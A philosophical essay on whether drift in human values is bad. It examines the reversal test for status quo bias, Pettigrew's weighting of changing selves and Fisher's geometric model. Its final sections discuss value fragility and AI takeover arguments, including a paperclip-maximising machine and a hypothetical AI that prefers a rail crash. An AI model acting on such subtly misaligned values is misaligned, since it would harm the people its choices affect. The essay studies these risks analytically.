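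One can still apply the test by asking Maria about combinations of changes. Bostrom and Ord do something similar with a new enhancement that might increase inequality. They note that it might be better to allow the enhancement and make it affordable through public health care, and that one can in principle compare each pair of policies. If Maria rejected both the combined change and its reverse, she would again need to explain why.

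In practice there are too many combinations to judge. If each of ten values could rise a little, fall a little or stay the same, there would be 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, possible changes, and a person who had rejected all twenty changes to single values would have considered very few of them. The test is therefore most useful for values that have fairly separate effects. Concern for farm animals may be one, but family loyalty is not, because it affects care, inheritance, hiring and much else. To this extent Clarke is right that the test applies less widely than Bostrom and Ord supposed.

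### Shared norms and the cost of changing

Many norms work only when most people follow them. In a country where everyone expects employers to choose the best candidate, a manager who hires her cousin treats the other applicants unfairly. If everyone there relied on relatives for work instead, refusing to hire him might leave him with nowhere to turn. In either case, one person can do harm by departing from the norm.

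Bostrom and Ord notice a similar effect with equality. If a person has average welfare in a society, making that person better or worse off increases inequality. Equality is then at a local optimum with respect to that person's welfare, and this is no coincidence. Similarly, a person who moves away from a shared norm in either direction reduces agreement.

This explains why individuals should often keep to the norm, but it doesn't show that the norm is at the best level. If everyone in Maria's country moved from ten to nine together, they would agree as much as before. But real populations don't move together, so for some decades old people might count on help from children who no longer felt obliged to give it. The need for agreement is therefore a reason to expect a difficult transition.

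Some critics of the test suspect that disputes about change may really be about the difficulty of the transition. One can check this by asking Maria to imagine that the change is over and that laws, pensions and expectations have adapted to it. If she thinks the country would then be better than it is now, she doesn't regard the present level as the best, and she only has to consider whether the improvement is worth the difficulty of the transition.

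The harm from a transition happens only once, so it matters less over a long period. Suppose a change in values causes 30 units of harm during the transition and then does 2 units of good a year. The good equals the harm after 15 years and reaches 600 units after 300 years. Transition harm can therefore be a strong reason not to change a country's norms within a decade, but it is a poor reason to want people three centuries from now to share our norms.

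The calculation assumes that the new level is better and that it lasts. If family partiality fell from ten to nine, returned to ten and fell again, people would go through the disruption of each transition and gain little. This is a good argument against constant fluctuation, but it would apply equally to a society whose figure was five or twenty. Slower change is also less disruptive, because when a change takes several generations, people can make their plans under the norms they will grow old with. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defends status quo bias as a natural caution that favours slow change over rapid change. Someone with only this kind of caution could accept a future with very different values, as long as people came to them gradually.

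## Why does almost any change look worse to those who hold the values?

Maria thinks a brother's need should count about ten times as much as a stranger's, but she could not explain why nine and eleven would both be worse for her country. The explanation may simply be that she judges both by her own figure. If people moved to nine, they would sometimes help a stranger whose need was nine and a half times their brother's, and Maria would think they should have helped the brother. If they moved to eleven, they would sometimes turn away a stranger whose need was ten and a half times their brother's, and she would think that wrong too. Someone who had grown up with a figure of five would object to four and six for the same reason.

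Nobody can explain a preference about intelligence or life span in this way. Someone who wonders whether people should live to 80 or 120 can judge both life spans by the same views about happiness, fairness and so on. But a change in her values would also change her *standard of evaluation*, the values by which she judges whether a change is for the better.

### A model of judging by one's own values

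Suppose a value can take any level from 0 to 100. Let *v* be the level a person holds, and *w* the level people hold in some possible future. Assume that future people act on their values and that the person judges the results by her own. She then gives that future a score of

−(*w* − *v*)²

The loss grows with the square of the shift because a larger shift makes disagreements both more frequent and larger. If Maria's compatriots moved from ten to eight instead of nine, she would disagree with about twice as many of their choices, and by about twice as much on average, so the loss would be about four times as great.

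The score is zero when *w* equals *v* and negative everywhere else. Every departure therefore looks worse to the person, whether her own level is 10 or 90, and she need not be attached to the present at all. Suppose a society moves from 30 to 40 and then to 50 over several centuries. People at each level would score its history as follows:

| Judge's own level | Society at 30 | Society at 40 | Society at 50 |
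|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | −100 | −400 |
| 40 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 50 | −400 | −100 | 0 |

The people at the end see steady progress, and the people at the beginning would have seen steady decline.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025) attributes a similar thought to a sceptic about moral progress. Optimists point out that people now condemn slavery and aggressive war more widely than they once did. The sceptic replies that anyone who accepts the mainstream morals of their day will naturally think them closer to correct than earlier ones. The sceptic considers this nearly an analytic truth, one that is true because of what its words mean. Someone raised with the values of Spartan warriors or Virginian plantation owners would think that we had gone wrong. This fits the theory that values drift at random, but it would be equally true if they were improving.

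As a complication, Schwitzgebel notes that people have always complained that the young fall short of some imagined past ideal. The model predicts such complaints from older people whose own values stayed at 40 while their society moved to 50. It is worse at explaining complaints from people who do not live up to the old ideal themselves.

### What becomes of the reversal test

The reversal test depends on the assumption that unbiased people seldom reject both an increase and a decrease. Suppose 100 biased and 100 unbiased people are asked about raising and lowering intelligence, and 90 of the biased but only 10 of the unbiased reject both changes. Of the 100 people who reject both, 90 are biased, so this answer is strong evidence of bias.

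Now suppose the same 200 people answer questions about a value, and that each of them holds it at their society's present level. If they all judge by their own values, all 200 will reject both changes. Half of them are biased, but that was already true before anyone answered. In general, a person's answer multiplies the odds that they are biased by this ratio:

P(rejects both | biased) ÷ P(rejects both | unbiased)

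The ratio is 9 for intelligence and 1 for the value. When it is 1, the answer is no evidence of bias.

When applied to values, the reversal test mostly separates people who disagree with their society from people who agree with it. Suppose Erik thinks it is right to pay 22 per cent extra for meat from well-kept animals, while the average figure in his country is 20. He passes the test because he would favour a small increase in the average. If the average rose to 22, he would reject a change in either direction and fail, though he would be no more biased than before.

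The strength of an objection may still be informative. In the model, a shift of ten points is a hundred times as bad as a shift of one point. Someone who minds the small shift almost as much as the large one is probably either reacting to change itself or afraid that the small shift will lead to a larger one.

Maria can cite her own figure to answer the suspicion that she prefers ten because it is current, but the figure won't persuade anyone who prefers five. Her figure also presumably matches her country's because she learned it there. She may have come to prefer the present level as someone comes to like a room at whatever temperature it happens to be. If so, the match between her standard and the present level is no evidence that the level is good.

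### People who do not judge by their present values

The model assumes that people judge the future only by their present values, but many people do not. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking a waste of time. Yet Giang wishes he cared slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about frivolity. If his level of seriousness is 90 and he would like it to be 80, his present level scores −100, a level of 85 scores −25 and a level of 95 scores −225. He would welcome a small decrease, so he passes the reversal test even when it is applied to his own values.

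People who value diversity are a more limited exception. A woman at level 50 might prefer a population split evenly between 45 and 55 to one in which everyone agreed with her. But the average is 50 in both cases, and if she likes variety equally well wherever the average lies, she will still want it to stay at 50. She would welcome a shift of the whole population up or down only if she also wanted variety between generations.

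People who think they may be morally mistaken use a different standard, *reflective endorsement*, which is the approval a person would still give after learning more and thinking longer. They want the future to be good by the values they would hold if they knew better.

Admitting that one may be wrong is not enough to make a change attractive. Suppose Maria thinks the right figure for partiality is equally likely to be eight or twelve. If her country stays at ten, it will be two away from the right figure either way, for an expected score of −4. If it moves to nine, it will be either one or three away, and the expected score falls to −5. Ten is still her best guess. But if she suspects that people generally favour their relatives too much, she might think eight is three times as likely as twelve. Her best guess is then nine, and she should welcome a decrease.

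One might object that Maria should already have changed her figure to nine. Pettigrew considers a principle of this kind for beliefs. If someone knows that tomorrow they will be either 60 or 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, and thinks the two equally likely, they should be 65 per cent confident today. If values were beliefs about what is objectively good, people who followed this principle would already hold the values they expected, on average, to reach by reflection, so their present values would be at the peak after all. But Pettigrew thinks the principle is too restrictive and finds it implausible that there is one objectively correct set of values. Feelings also often lag behind opinions. Many people have decided that they ought to care more about animals but do not yet do so.

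It is also unclear why the values people wish they had should have more authority than the ones they have. Pettigrew imagines wishing he preferred Handel to a television talent show, then hating himself for the snobbery of that wish. He says that reflection can reveal a contradiction in someone's values, but that if there is none, it is hard to say whether we should judge the supposed improvement by the old values or the new ones.

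Nebel finds a related problem in attempts to show that status quo bias is irrational. Some philosophers hold that a preference is irrational if the person would lose it under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed and thinking clearly. Nebel replies that people often keep their preference for the status quo when they learn more. Requiring the ideal person to ignore what is current would assume that being current is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. Values raise a further problem, because a person who set aside all her present values would have nothing left to judge by. She must start from some of the values she has, so the standard she reaches by reflection will probably be closer to her own values than to those of someone from a very different society.

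These exceptions restore a little of the reversal test's force. Suppose that 20 of the 100 unbiased people, like Giang, welcome some change in their own values, but only 1 of the 100 biased people does. Of the 21 people who welcome a change, 20 are unbiased, so welcoming one is good evidence that a person is not biased. Of the 179 who reject both changes, 99 are biased, which is only about 55 per cent.

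### Would you still prefer these values if they were not current?

Nebel's account of status quo bias suggests an alternative to the reversal test, which is to ask people whether they would keep their preference if they learned that the favoured option was not the status quo. This question works fairly well for a society's values, because people can be wrong about what those values are. Suppose a better survey shows that people in Maria's country put the figure for partiality at seven. If Maria now says that seven is about right and that ten would be too clannish, she was probably favouring whatever she took to be current. If she still prefers ten, and begins to wish that her compatriots were more devoted to their families, her preference did not depend on the status quo. The question can therefore distinguish between two people who both fail the reversal test.

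Maria might also change her mind because she respects her compatriots' judgement, or because she concludes that a country can manage quite well at seven.

Keeping the preference also does not show that it is a good one. A plantation owner who discovered that most of his neighbours secretly opposed slavery might go on supporting it. This would show only that custom was not his reason for supporting it.

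The question is much less useful when it is about a person's own values. Maria knows what she thinks about families, so she has to imagine thinking something else, for example that her figure is seven. She will say that ten is still better if she judges by her actual values, and that seven is better if she judges by the imagined ones. Whether or not people are biased, they will keep their preference if they take the question in the first way and lose it if they take it in the second, so their answers are again no evidence of bias.

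People occasionally discover that they lack a value they thought they had. A manager who believes he treats his staff fairly may find from his records that he has always promoted the people who flatter him. If he still thinks fairness is better and tries to change, he did not prefer it merely because he thought he already had it. Few people make such a discovery about more than one or two of their values.

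### Giving weight to past and future values

Even if neither test can show that people who judge by their own values are biased, they may still be wrong to use only those values. Nebel offers some support for judging by one's own values when he asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. To be a great player, he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy. He is inclined to think that his present attitudes can legitimately affect which life is better for him, since a very different point of view may be so alien to him that it seems irrelevant. But his argument is about what is good for one person, and people in three hundred years will not find their own values alien, even if we would.

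Pettigrew proposes an alternative to judging by present values alone. He asks how a person should choose when her values have changed or may change, and suggests that she treat herself as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values those selves give it. If self *i* gives an outcome the value *Uᵢ* and has weight *αᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the outcome's overall value is

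*α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ*

When she is uncertain about the outcome, she takes the expected value, using her present beliefs.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she would find police work frustrating because it leaves so little room for self-direction. But she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity more, and that she would then probably enjoy the work. With figures that Pettigrew uses, her selves value the two careers as follows:

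| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Aneri should choose conservation if she goes by her present values. If all three selves have equal weight, the police career scores higher, at about 7.3 to 6. It scores higher whenever her future self in the police has more than a quarter of the weight.

Pettigrew wants to avoid two extremes. A person who could never rationally give up her current values would risk becoming parochial, while someone who would accept any change in her values to get more of what she would then want can hardly value anything very much now.

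Pettigrew's book is about individuals, but his blog post summarising it, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), mentions that societies face similar problems when they think about shaping humanity's far future. Suppose a society has to write a permanent rule based on some value into its constitution. Past generations held the value at 40, the present generation holds it at 50, and future generations will hold it at 80 whatever anyone does. If each generation scores the rule by its squared distance from that generation's level, the best rule is at the weighted average of the three levels.

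| Weight of past | Weight of present | Weight of future | Best level for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 51 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 49 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 56.7 |

Once we give other generations some weight, the present level is best only by coincidence, so the reversal test is a fair challenge again. But the weights also determine whether the rule should be above or below the present level.

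The method has more trouble when people are choosing which values future generations will have. In the model, people at every level give a world run on their own values the top score of zero. Future people would be equally satisfied at 20 or at 80, so their scores, however heavily weighted, give no reason to choose one level over the other. Pettigrew describes a similar problem with policies that steer people's choices in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022). One proposed test of such a policy is whether the people it affects approve of it by their own values, but they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed those values.

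In practice, some values are easier to satisfy than others, and giving weight to future people favours the easy ones. Pettigrew shows that equal weights can lead to an ugly result. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either work to reform it or teach herself to approve of it. The figures could be the same as Aneri's, with 2 for the oppression as she sees it now, 6 for the reformed society, and 18 for the oppression once she approved of it. Under equal weights, she should give up on reform, a conclusion Pettigrew calls monstrous in some cases.

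He suggests in response that selves should usually get more weight the closer their values are to the present self's. The woman could then give the self that approves of oppression less than a quarter of the weight, and choose reform. But this brings the method back towards judging by present values. If we applied it to generations, we would give little weight to the people whose values are very unlike ours, which are the values we were most likely to misjudge.

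### How much weight should each generation have?

Pettigrew thinks there are few rational constraints on the weights. He instead offers considerations to reflect on, most of which depend on how closely two selves are connected. The selves may share memories, beliefs or values, or one may benefit from sacrifices the other made.

The last of these is Pettigrew's main reason for giving weight to the past. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Roshni, who is leaning slightly against going to university. Her late grandmother, who worked long hours and put her own interests aside for the family's education, wanted her to go. Pettigrew thinks Roshni could reasonably go for that reason, and that people may likewise give weight to what their own past selves wanted.

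The argument extends to earlier generations, who built much of what we use. It gives no weight to people in the distant future, who have done nothing for us and will share none of our memories. Their claim on us is that our choices will affect them. In Open for Debate, Pettigrew says that a person must give her future selves some weight because her choices will affect them, but he accepts that this does not settle how much. The number of generations matters too. If each of the next hundred generations had only a hundredth of the present generation's weight, together they would count for as much as it does.

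The method also requires a common scale. Aneri's future self gives police work an 18, but we can use that number only if we can compare her satisfaction with the present Aneri's. If the right figure were 9, equal weights would favour conservation by 6 to about 4.3. Comparing the satisfaction of people who live centuries apart, under different values, would be even harder.

In a later essay, *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023), Pettigrew compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that passes from one member to another. The head may give some extra weight to her own projects, but she also has duties to her colleagues, and she may fear a successor who will undo her work. Pettigrew asks why an earlier self should have authority over a later one, as when a vegetarian leaves instructions that she must never eat meat, even if she develops dementia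 and asks for it. He thinks we should be very slow to impose on people values they no longer hold.

The present generation is in much the same position as the head of department, except that it cannot consult its distant successors. It has to set the weights itself, and will probably use its own values to do so. People who care more about tradition will tend to give more weight to the past, and those who care more about self-government to the future.

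## Is a random shift in values likely to be worse by any standard?

People who judge the future by their present values will dislike almost any departure from them. People who think present values are mistaken can't object for the same reason, since some departures would bring us closer to the values they consider right. They may still object to value drift on the ground that undirected change is more likely to take us further from those values than closer to them, just as a lost hiker who walks in a random direction is more likely to end up further from home than nearer.

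The strength of this objection depends on how far values move and in how many ways they can change. A model from evolutionary biology makes the effects of both easier to work out.

### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published the model in 1930. The model, as described in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the best-adapted organism as another point. A mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

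The same geometry works for values. Let each of *n* values be a dimension, and suppose that the ideal set of values lies at distance *d* from ours. The ideal can be any standard of evaluation, such as the values we would reach by reflection or those of a particular critic. Now suppose our values take a step of length *r* in a random direction, at an angle θ to the direction of the ideal. By the law of cosines, the new squared distance from the ideal is

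*d*² + *r*² − 2*dr* cos θ

The step helps if this is less than *d*², which means that

cos θ > *r*/(2*d*)

The cosine is 1 for a step straight towards the ideal, 0 for a step at right angles to that direction and −1 for a step straight away from the ideal. A step at right angles always does harm, and a long step must point more directly at the ideal than a short one to avoid doing harm.

When there are many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to the ideal. The squared cosines of the angles between a step and *n* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/*n* on average. The cosine of a random step therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, and for large *n* it roughly follows a normal distribution. The chance that the step helps is about

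1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/(2*d*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. With 26 values and an ideal at distance 1, the results are as follows:

| Length of step | Chance that it helps | Chance that neither it nor the opposite step helps | Mean squared distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 99% | 2 |

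In one dimension there are only two directions, so a random step has a 50 per cent chance of being an improvement if it is shorter than 2*d*, where *d* is the distance from the ideal. A longer step never helps, because even in the right direction it overshoots the ideal by too much. With more dimensions, the chance is close to 50 per cent only for very short steps. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* notes that large mutations almost always harm organisms that are already near the best point. Large random changes in values would likewise almost always harm a society whose values were already nearly right.

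The last column of the table doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because the cosine averages zero and the mean squared distance after the step is always *d*² + *r*². In one dimension, for example, a step of 0.5 leaves us either 0.5 or 1.5 from the ideal, and the mean of the squares, 0.25 and 2.25, is 1.25. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses an equivalent result for mutations, whose average harm depends on their size and not on where the organism started.

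If harm grows with squared distance, an undirected step of length *r* therefore increases harm by *r*² on average by every standard. Erik, who thinks people care too little about animals, should expect the same average loss as someone who thinks present values are nearly perfect, though the step is more likely to be an improvement by his standard. If he puts the ideal at distance 5, a step of 0.5 helps about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent at distance 1. Someone who has no idea which standard is right should also expect to lose *r*², because the average loss is the same under all of them.

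Slow drift is less disruptive than a sudden shift, but in the long run it leads to values that are no better. After 100 independent steps of 0.1, the mean squared distance has risen from 1 to 2, as it would after a single step of length 1. Yet the first small step had a 40 per cent chance of helping, so on its own it would have seemed little cause for worry.

### What this means for the reversal test

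Someone can oppose undirected change without believing that present values are the best. In the table, our values are one unit away from the ideal, and random steps are still harmful on average. However, a step of 0.5 straight towards the ideal would cut the squared distance from 1 to 0.25. More generally, for any value that differs from the ideal, a small enough change in the right direction would help if the other values stayed the same.

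The reversal test is therefore a good reply to someone who says that no change in our values could be an improvement, but it doesn't count against someone who says that a random change is a bad gamble. The opposite of a random change is another random change, so anyone who rejects the first should also reject the second.

The test is also weaker against people who reject two specific changes, if each affects many values at once. Suppose a country becomes a little more individualistic, less religious, more patient and fonder of novelty, for a total step of 0.5. With 26 values, there is about an 80 per cent chance that both this shift and its exact opposite would do harm, because each is mostly a move sideways. A person could therefore be right to dislike both without any great coincidence. For a total step of 0.1, the chance is only 20 per cent, and it approaches zero as the step gets smaller.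 The test remains mostly effective for small changes in one value, such as the change in family partiality that Maria rejected but could not explain why.

The argument against random shifts in values is not a reason to resist a particular reform. A campaign to improve the treatment of farm animals, for example, has a known direction, and people can discuss whether that direction is good.

Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar worry, which they call the argument from risk. They reply that a change may turn out much better than expected as well as much worse, so uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. They add that people may find the dangers of a change easier to picture than its benefits, which would strengthen any bias they already had.

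Random change in values meets their condition, at least in the model. With 26 values and an ideal at distance 1, a step of 0.5 has an expected gain of about 0.009 and an expected loss of about 0.26, nearly thirty times the gain. For a step of 0.1, the expected loss is still about twice the expected gain.

People would raise intelligence for its benefits, and Bostrom and Ord expect cleverer people to be better at curing diseases and reducing poverty. There is no similar reason to expect benefits from an undirected shift in values, since it is as likely to make people care less about truth or poverty as to make them care more. Bostrom and Ord's reply therefore answers people who oppose a promising reform only because its effects are uncertain, but not people who oppose undirected shifts in values.

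### Linear losses and losses that level off

The average loss of *r*² depends on harm growing with the square of the distance. If harm grows in proportion to distance instead, a random step in one dimension causes no loss on average, as long as it is no longer than *d*. From a distance of 1, a step of 0.5 leads to 0.5 or 1.5, and the mean is still 1. Someone who thinks of values as a single scale from conservative to liberal could therefore be indifferent to drift.

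With more dimensions, the sideways part of the step makes the average worse again, though by less than before. With 26 values, a step of 0.5 raises the mean distance from 1 to about 1.11, and a step of 1 raises it to about 1.41.

Random change can be a good gamble if losses level off, because a society with very bad values then has little left to lose. Fisher used a bell curve, on which fitness drops steeply at middle distances from the peak and hardly at all far from it. On such a curve in *n* dimensions, a small random step improves the average outcome if the starting point is more than √*n* standard deviations from the peak. In one dimension, this threshold is one standard deviation, where a society would still have about 61 per cent of the greatest possible value. In 26 dimensions, it is about 5.1 standard deviations, where a society would have only about two millionths of that value.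 Some drift might therefore be welcome to a person who measures values on one scale, but someone who sees 26 independent values should welcome it only if she thinks the present almost worthless.

### Values that change together

Real values don't change independently. People who become less religious, for example, often change their minds about sex and authority too. Biologists have extended Fisher's model to cover correlated changes. *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation* uses one matrix, *S*, to describe how much each trait matters and how the traits interact, and another, *M*, to describe how mutations change traits together. If harm is quadratic and steps have no average direction, the mean loss is the sum of the diagonal entries of *SM*. This sum is never negative, so correlation can change the size of the average loss but can't turn it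 into a gain.

Correlation between changes in different values can greatly affect the chance of an improvement, though. Suppose the ideal society would have one unit more liberty and one unit more generosity than ours, so our squared distance from it is 2. If liberty and generosity always rise or fall together by half a unit, with equal probability, the squared distance becomes either 0.5 or 4.5, and the chance of improvement is 50 per cent. If one always rises by half a unit when the other falls by half a unit, the squared distance is always 2.5, so there is no chance of improvement. The mean squared distance after the change is 2.5 in both cases.

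A tendency in the right direction has a larger effect. The mean squared distance falls whenever the average cosine is greater than *r*/(2*d*). At distance 1, this threshold is 0.25 for steps of 0.5 but only 0.05 for steps of 0.1. If small changes in values are even slightly more likely to be good than bad, because people learn from experience or argue with one another, a series of them could be worth the risk. The conclusion that drift is harmful therefore depends on assuming that nothing guides it.

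The ideal might also move. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, study a population that adapts to gradually changing conditions. Similarly, the best attitude to thrift may depend on how rich a society is. Keeping values fixed would then leave people further and further behind the ideal, but random changes would not help them catch up. They would have to change their values in response to the new conditions.

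### Keeping good changes and reversing bad ones

Even random changes can be useful to people who can try them out and keep only the good ones. Evolution works roughly like this. In Fisher's original model, every mutation that spreads brings the organism closer to the optimum.

If people could undo every harmful step without loss, only the gains would count. With 26 values and an ideal at distance 1, the expected gain from each attempt would be about 0.011 for steps of 0.1, 0.016 for steps of 0.25 and 0.009 for steps of 0.5. Medium-length steps do best because short ones achieve little and long ones rarely succeed. The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached a similar conclusion about mutations, since very small beneficial ones give so little advantage that chance often eliminates them.

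This requires people to recognise a bad change by the standard they had before it. They may manage that with a law or a school curriculum, but probably not with their deepest values, for the reason Hanson gave. A society could reduce the problem by letting a few communities try new ways of living while the others watch, but the others would still need to agree on what counts as success.

Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, show how badly selection can go without such agreement. They altered Fisher's model so that two parties with different best points each control some of the changes. Each party accepts any change that brings the organism closer to its own best point. The organism never settles. If all changes are equally likely, it spends at least half its time outside the range between the two best points, where both parties would prefer it to move back.

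For example, suppose one party's ideal level of some value is 40, the other's is 60, and the current level is 45. The second party would accept a jump to 74, which is 14 from its ideal instead of 15. The first party would then accept a jump to 7, which is 33 from its ideal instead of 34. Each jump benefits the party that accepts it, but together they leave both parties worse off.

Rautiala and Gardner also found that a conflict over one trait harms other traits that both parties agree about, because each party will accept a change that damages those traits if it gains enough on the disputed one. With two or more traits, both parties would do better in the long run by letting the other have its way completely. The harm to agreed traits disappears if each change affects only one trait. The political equivalent would be voting on issues separately rather than choosing between party programmes.

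The model allows jumps of any size, but a population's values rarely jump from 45 to 74. If values changed in small steps, the level would mostly stay between the two ideals. The result would be more worrying if people became able to change their own or their children's values quickly.

### Is value fragile?

In the geometric model, a small shift does only a little harm, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, thinks some apparently small differences in values would be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are derived in detail from human morals and from the standards we use to revise them.

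Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories we could never understand, but he thinks such a future will come about only if someone values it and works for it. If human values lose their influence, he expects something dull and pointless, like a universe that a machine has filled with paperclips. He says that changing our morals for the better, rather than at random, requires a criterion of improvement that exists only in human brains. This fits the geometric argument that a long random step through a space of many dimensions hardly ever leads to an improvement.

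Yudkowsky's claim about fragility goes further, and he supports it with three imaginary minds that each lack one part of human values. The first has no sense of boredom, so it repeats a single ideal experience forever. The second wants the feelings that come with discovery, love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really discovered, loved or helped anyone. The third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it can't enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether the third is possible. He concludes that losing any one of several values could make the future worthless.

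Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that each of these examples removes one part of human values entirely, which tells us little about what happens when a part changes slightly. She compares values to faces. A drawing without a nose hardly looks like a face, but computer programs that learn to draw faces from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns values from many examples would be more likely to get boredom slightly wrong. Grace says she can't describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic, and doubts that a slightly different concept of justice would be.

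Suppose the worth of a future is the product of 26 components, each between 0 and 1. If one component falls to zero, so does the total, as in Yudkowsky's examples. If one falls by 5 per cent, the total also falls by just 5 per cent, as Grace would expect. But if all 26 fall by 5 per cent, only about 26 per cent of the total is left, and if all fall by 10 per cent, about 6 per cent is left. Small errors can therefore be serious if they affect every value.

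Children also learn many of their values from examples, so values are probably slightly distorted from one generation to the next rather than lost. However, each generation learns mainly from the one before it, so these small errors will accumulate if they are random and nobody corrects them.

Grace's other objection is that human values occupy a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree somewhat after much reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. She argues that a future controlled by an AI with values in this region would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other humans. By the same reasoning, if our descendants' values stay within the range that people hold today, a future they control should be no worse for us, on average, than one our contemporaries control.

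Extreme fragility would also be an awkward reason to preserve exactly the values we have. If nearly all value disappears a short distance from the ideal, present values are worth protecting only if they are already extremely close to it. Someone who thinks we still have a lot to learn about morality would have to say that a future run on today's values would also be almost worthless, so we would have little to lose from drift. Yudkowsky can avoid this conclusion because he also wants future agents to inherit our standards for revising morals.

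### Small differences and extreme optimisation

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility more carefully, as the claim that if two agents would still have slightly different values after reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will by default be of little value to the other. Optimising intensely means searching an enormous range of possible worlds and bringing about the one that scores highest by the agent's own values. Two agents may agree about all the familiar options and still disagree about which of these worlds is best.

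AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient producers of pleasure, and the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. The usual reply is that they might come to agree if they thought about it long enough.

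*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about this kind of disagreement. In one of its examples, an AI controls two railway switches, which it can set in four ways. People rate the four outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The AI agrees with the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1, so it will choose the crash.

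Cross and colleagues' most general result applies to a world that varies continuously. However rarely two sets of values disagree by more than a small amount, fully optimising for one can still lead to the worst outcome by the other. To prove this, they take the human ratings and add a very narrow spike at the outcome people like least. They acknowledge that such a spike is unnatural, and that they have shown only that disastrous differences exist, not that they are likely.

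A shift in values can make outcomes worse by the original standard even if it only changes how much weight each value gets. For example, if people want a restaurant to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers, an AI that wants both but gives too much weight to the number of meals might sacrifice satisfaction completely. Changes in human values are often like this, since people in different periods may care about the same things in different proportions. The harm depends on which combinations are possible. If the restaurant could satisfy every customer without serving fewer meals, the difference in weights would not matter.

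Whether a small difference is dangerous thus depends on what "small" means. Agreement in nearly all cases offers little protection, because an optimiser may seek out the exception, but agreement to within a small margin in every case offers a good deal. If two people's ratings never differ by more than 0.05, each will rate the other's favourite outcome at most 0.1 below their own. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, closeness in every case would rule out the worst outcomes, but probably no one could guarantee it for an AI.

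Carlsmith thinks some degree of extreme optimisation is important to the case for fragility, and he describes values to which the fragility claim doesn't apply. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will soon be satisfied and leave room for everything else. So will an agent with modest wants who also cares somewhat about what others want. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may be fairly content with any future that contains little of it, even one full of paperclips. He also expects he would think quite highly of the futures that various other people would choose after reflection.

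Fragility is therefore a weak reason to fear ordinary value drift. Human societies have never come close to optimising the world for one precise set of values. They have limited power and rely on compromise and habit, and under those conditions people with somewhat different values mostly want similar things. The danger would be much greater if some future power could reshape the world to suit its own values.

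### Distrust of everyone else

*An even deeper atheism* asks what would follow if value were as fragile as some arguments about AI suggest, so that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless future. Human beings also differ in their values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant experiences inside a machine, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If these friends still held their views after reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a machine that maximized paperclips.

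The reasoning applies beyond people with unusual opinions. Even two utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect happiness, and each would then regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Everyone would have to conclude that the future could be good only if they themselves controlled it.

If every small difference in values is disastrous, people cannot trust even their own later selves. A person's values may shift slightly when she reads a book, falls in love or feels ill. Only her present self could safely rule the universe, and only until her values next shifted.

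Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says that it isn't Yudkowsky's view. He presents it as where certain assumptions tend to lead: that value is fragile, that someone will optimise the future intensely, that capable agents usually seek power, and that reflection can lead to many different places. Anyone who wants to trust others has to reject or soften at least one of these assumptions. One way is to claim that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected. Carlsmith replies that this is a convenient empirical claim that needs a defence, though he expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values.

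The same difficulty faces anyone who argues for preserving "our" values on the grounds that they are extremely fragile. If small differences in values are disastrous, there are no shared values to preserve, only those of one person at one moment. If people's values differ today without being disastrous for one another, small changes over time need not be disastrous either.

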